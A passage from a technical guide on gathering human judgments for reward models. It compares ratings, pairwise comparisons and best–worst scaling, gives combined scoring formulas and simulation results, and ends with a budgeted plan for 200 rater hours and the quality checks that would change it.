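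Agreement between the two formulas does not show that the scores are right, because both use the same comparisons and the same reference paintings. If all five experts are lenient, the final scores will be too high. Choosing the paintings with the least disagreement also selects some that the experts agreed on by chance. A developer can reduce this risk by having a second group of raters check the agreed scores.

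### From paintings to chatbot answers

Judging a painting resembles judging a chatbot's answer in that trained people weigh several criteria, some of them matters of taste, without an answer key. But a painting doesn't need to be checked for factual errors such as a false date, and an expert can take it in much faster than a rater can read a long answer. The median time per pair in PPAINT was under half a minute.

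The number of judgments per item differs even more. Most answers in a reward model's training set appear in only one comparison, so the four steps suit small, fixed sets, such as 20 language models in a ranking or 50 answers used as reference items.

A developer can score a larger collection by comparing each item with a few from such a set. Zhao and colleagues had a model that reads images compare every pair in a pool of 50 paintings, then compare each of about 2,950 others with only ten from the pool. This took about 31,000 judgments, whereas comparing every pair in the full collection would have taken 4.5 million. After the model was trained on scores from these comparisons, its ratings correlated with the experts' mean ratings at 0.621, compared with 0.482 after training on its direct ratings. The judge was a model, so a developer would need to test the method with people before using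 it for human feedback.

### One formula for both formats

A reward model can learn from both formats directly if one formula covers them. *The Benefits of Diversity* proposes such a formula under the name SCoRa, short for "Scoring from Comparisons and Ratings". For comparisons it is the Bradley–Terry formula. A rating counts as a comparison between the item and an imaginary item whose score is a threshold t:

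P(thumbs-up for A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − t)))

The previous section used a similar device for "both answers are bad", with the threshold fixed at 0. Here the program estimates the threshold from the data. For a scale with more levels, give the levels evenly spaced values v from −1 to 1. In the simplest version, the probability of each level is then proportional to

exp(v × (r(A) − t))

On a five-point scale, an answer 2 above the threshold t gets the top level 64% of the time, the second-highest 23% and the middle one 9%. Graded comparisons follow the same rule, with r(B) in place of t.

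Training minimizes one total:

loss = −Σ log P(each comparison) − Σ log P(each rating) + penalty for extreme scores

Suppose the comparisons place A one point above B, and the ratings place B half a point below the threshold. Then A is half a point above the threshold, even though nobody has rated A.

*The Benefits of Diversity* proves that this loss has a single best solution and that raising a rating never lowers the item's estimated score relative to the threshold. The proofs cover models that add up fixed features of each item, but they do not extend to large neural networks, whose training may reach different solutions.

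Using a single threshold treats all raters as equally strict. A natural way to extend the formula to a group is to give each person a separate threshold and shrink it toward the group's average. Ana, who is strict, would then have a higher threshold than Ben, who is lenient, but their comparisons would enter the formula unchanged.

The formula should also allow one format to be noisier than the other. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) gives each format its own precision β:

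P(A over B) = Φ(β₁ × (r(A) − r(B)))

P(favorable rating of A) = Φ(β₀ × (r(A) − t))

Doubling all scores and the threshold while halving both precisions leaves every probability the same, so the data cannot determine the unit of the scores. Developers can still estimate the ratio of β₁ to β₀, which they need to divide a budget between the formats.

For numerical ratings, *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) uses a straight line to connect the two formats:

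rating = a × quality + b + noise

The straight-line model estimates a, b and the relative noise of ratings together with the quality of each image. A straight line cannot represent the scale when many answers get the top rating, so the level-by-level formula is safer for strong language models.

### When a mixture wins in simulation

The near-tie between the formats in SCoRa's simulations, mentioned earlier, arose with equal costs and randomly chosen items. The mixture won under a different set of assumptions:

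- A comparison costs three or eight times as much as a rating.
- A few of the 100 items are far better than the rest.
- Errors on the best items count most. The weight of an item is exp(true score), so an item three points above another counts 20 times as much.
- The simulated raters rate first, and most comparisons then go to highly rated items. The chance of choosing a pair is proportional to exp(estimated score of A + estimated score of B).

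In the most favorable case, using both formats raised the weighted correlation with the true scores to more than 0.9, from about 0.6 with either format alone. The split between formats made little difference as long as each received at least 10% of the budget.

Thumbs-up ratings quickly identify the good items but are slow to separate them from one another. Two answers that are 4 and 6 points above the threshold would get a thumbs-up 98.2% and 99.8% of the time, so telling them apart would take hundreds of ratings. In a direct comparison, the better one would win 88% of the time.

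That most favorable case used a budget equal to 1,000 ratings per item, and the program also had information on which of five groups each item belonged to. *The Benefits of Diversity* acknowledges that collecting many independent ratings of one item from the same person is unrealistic.

The condition with comparisons alone was also at a disadvantage because it chose its pairs at random. An additional simulation removed this disadvantage by using comparisons in both phases. When a comparison cost three times as much as a rating, the best result still came from starting with ratings and spending about half of the budget on each format.

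All of this evidence comes from simulations, in which the artificial raters followed the formula, shared one threshold, and never got tired or copied a displayed score. The simulations show that a mixture of ratings and comparisons can work better than either alone, but finding out how often it does requires judgments from real people.

*Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026) uses a related design with real viewers and images that record the direction of light as well as its brightness. Viewers first rated the images, and only pairs with equal ratings were then compared. For 50 answers spread evenly over five levels, this would reduce the number of pairs from 1,225 to 225. However, the comparisons cannot correct a rating that put an answer in the wrong level.

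### Rating two or more answers side by side

One page can collect both ratings and comparisons. In *SAM Audio* (2025), which presents a model that extracts a chosen sound from a recording, evaluators heard two models' outputs, scored each from 1 to 5 and then said which they preferred. Scoring outputs side by side rather than separately narrowed the margin of error on the difference between models by up to 20%, which cuts the cost of reaching the same precision by roughly 30%.

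Asking for a preference increased the gap between the two scores by about 0.15 points and raised agreement between evaluators. Part of this effect may come from evaluators wanting to be consistent, since someone who expects to name a winner has a reason to score it higher. The evaluators answered the preference question even when their scores differed. If the question had appeared only after a tie, they might have avoided ties to save a click, though the researchers did not test this.

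The combined page took about two minutes, twice as long as a comparison alone. A developer who needs only a winner would do better to collect twice as many comparisons.

When raters score answers side by side on one page, each score still depends on the neighboring answer. *SAM Audio* reports that a better output lowers the score of the one beside it, and therefore gives more weight to differences between scores than to average scores. In *Contrastive ESA*, where professional translators scored up to four translations together on a scale from 0 to 100, a stronger neighbor lowered a translation's score by about half a point on average.

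The number of translations shown at once seems to have mattered more. The ten systems' scores averaged about 73 when translators saw one translation at a time, 80 when they saw two and 77 when they saw three or four. A developer who changes the layout halfway through a project could mistake the resulting change in scores for an improvement in the system.

Showing three translations instead of one reduced the average difference between two translators' scores from 20.0 to 17.0 points, but did not clearly make each translator's own scores more consistent. Going from two translations to four saved no further time, and most translators preferred to see at most two or three. In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017), crowd workers also scored short texts side by side, two at a time on six-point scales, but reached only moderate agreement, with a correlation within items of 0.45.

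The best format may also vary from question to question. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) found that ranking summaries was more reliable than rating them when people judged coherence, but not when they judged repetition. Most of the summaries repeated little and the ranking form allowed no ties, so people may have ordered the summaries almost arbitrarily. A form could ask for a comparison of overall quality and a yes-or-no rating for each specific fault.

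### Best–worst scaling

In *best–worst scaling*, a person sees several items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. If A is best and D is worst, A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D. Two choices therefore give the order of five of the six pairs, all except B and C. An item's score is the share of times people chose it as best minus the share of times they chose it as worst.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared best–worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale. Crowd workers judged how positive 3,207 English words and short phrases were, making about 64,000 judgments in each format. For each format, the researchers repeatedly split the judgments into random halves and correlated the rankings from the two halves.

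| | Best–worst scaling | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All terms | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Phrases with words such as "might" or "should" | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong" | 0.79 | 0.17 |

Best–worst scaling matched the ratings' overall reliability of 0.95 with only 30% as many judgments. The last row covers just 83 phrases with similar scores, which lowers any correlation, but the gap between the formats is still large. When workers rated 180 of the terms twice, 37% of the second ratings differed from the first.

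Three best–worst judgments per term replace ten ratings, but each judgment requires reading four terms, so annotators read 12 terms instead of ten. Although single words take little time to read, with long chatbot answers the time saved over ratings could disappear.

Asking a rater to pick the best and worst of several answers takes less time than asking for separate comparisons. Suppose a rater needs one minute to read the prompt and one for each answer. A best–worst judgment of four answers takes five minutes and settles five pairs, while five separate comparisons take 15 minutes. The five results from a best–worst judgment are not independent, though, because if the rater picks the wrong answer as best, up to three of them are wrong.

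Best–worst scores are also only relative. Each judgment adds one "best" and one "worst", so if all items appear equally often, their scores average zero however good the items are. To track progress over time, a developer has to include reference items or collect some ratings.

### A plan for 200 rater hours

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new language model is better than the current one and whether its answers are good enough. The developer also wants data for adjusting an existing reward model. The figures below are illustrative. Ten raters work 20 hours each. As above, a rater spends one minute reading the prompt and one minute reading and judging each answer, so a rating takes two minutes and a comparison three. Both models have answered the same 5,000 prompts, drawn at random from real use.

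| Task | Judgments | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and practice, one hour per rater | – | 10.0 |
| Ratings of 20 reference items by every rater | 200 | 6.7 |
| Ratings of 600 answers, one rater each | 600 | 20.0 |
| Ratings of 200 shared answers, two raters each | 400 | 13.3 |
| Repeated ratings | 100 | 3.3 |
| Comparisons of 1,200 random pairs, one rater each | 1,200 | 60.0 |
| Comparisons of 200 shared random pairs, three raters each | 600 | 30.0 |
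| Comparisons of 600 pairs of strong answers | 600 | 30.0 |
| Repeated comparisons | 200 | 10.0 |
| Comparisons with the sides reversed | 200 | 10.0 |
| Reserve | – | 6.7 |
| Total | 4,100 | 200.0 |

Raters see one answer per page and rate it on a seven-level scale with a description of each level. Each of the two models writes 400 of the 800 new answers. Each pair contains one answer from each model to the same prompt. Raters don't compare answers they have already rated, so their earlier scores can't influence their choices.

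The repeated judgments come from the shared items, so the developer can see how often raters agree with themselves and with each other on the same material. The reversed pairs come from the 1,200 random pairs.

The developer includes the 600 pairs of strong answers because of the results of the SCoRa simulations. After collecting the other data, the developer trains a preliminary reward model and uses it to find prompts for which both answers score highly. These pairs help the reward model learn to distinguish excellent answers from good ones. Because they are not a random sample, the developer should estimate the new model's win rate only from the 1,400 random pairs, which gives a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

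If answer quality and rating noise each have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between the two models' average ratings has a standard error of about 0.1 points, so a real lead of 0.2 points would be barely detectable. This assumes that each rater scores about as many answers from one model as from the other, so that a rater's strictness affects both equally.

Two thousand pairs is a small set for training a reward model from scratch. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the one for InstructGPT. A developer with that goal should expand the two largest rows of comparisons and keep the checks roughly as they are, because the precision of the checks depends on how many there are, not on the size of the collection.

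### Results that would change the plan

The first 70 hours should go to practice, half of the reference items, the shared answers and pairs, and their repeats. The developer can then redirect the remaining 130 hours.

| Check | Expected | Result that calls for a change | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two raters' scores for shared answers | Correlation near 0.5 | Below 0.3 | Rewrite the level descriptions, or rate answers side by side |
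| Repeated ratings | Noise near 1 point | Above 1.5 points | Collect more ratings per answer and simplify the criteria |
| Repeated comparisons | About 75% the same | Below 60% | Allow ties, and check whether the pairs are nearly equal |
| Agreement on shared pairs | A little below the repeat rate | Far below it | Use more raters per pair and fewer pairs |
| Reversed pairs | Changed choices split evenly between left and right | A clear excess on one side | Add a position term to the model |
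| Late reference ratings minus early ones | Near 0 | More than 0.3 points | Review the standards, and correct the later ratings |

For the last check, the developer splits the reference items into two sets of ten. Half of the raters start with one set and half with the other, and everyone rates their remaining set near the end. The developer subtracts the agreed scores from the ratings and compares the early and late results to estimate the average drift, with a standard error of about 0.14 points. The developer can also use all 20 reference items to estimate each rater's offset to within about 0.22 points.

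The fourth check deserves the most attention. If raters repeat 85% of their own choices but agree with each other on only 60%, carelessness cannot be the main reason they disagree. They either want different things or understand the instructions differently. Briefly discussing ten contested pairs with the raters would probably show which, and would cost less than collecting another thousand judgments.

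Actual times and noise should decide how to divide the remaining hours. For two answers close in quality, and with the same assumptions as in the earlier calculation for equal reading, comparisons measure the gap between them more efficiently if

comparison noise / rating noise < 1.13 × √(time for two ratings / time for one comparison)

With two minutes per rating and three per comparison, the limit is 1.13 × √(4/3) = 1.30. If comparisons take five minutes, it falls to 1.01. The developer can estimate the ratio on the left, β₀/β₁, by fitting both formats with separate precisions. If the ratio is above the limit, the developer should move hours from the random comparisons to having the same person rate both answers. Even if the ratio is far below the limit, the developer should keep the single ratings, because it also wants to know whether the answers are good enough.

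Ratings and comparisons may also give different results for the models. Suppose the new model wins 60% of the random pairs but its average rating is no higher. If most ratings are already 6 or 7, the scale has too little room left to show an improvement, and the reserve should go to ratings on harder prompts. If the ratings are well spread, raters may be noticing something side by side, such as length, that matters little when they read one answer alone. The reserve would then pay for 200 ratings of answers from pairs the new model won, and raters would also be asked whether each answer contains an error.
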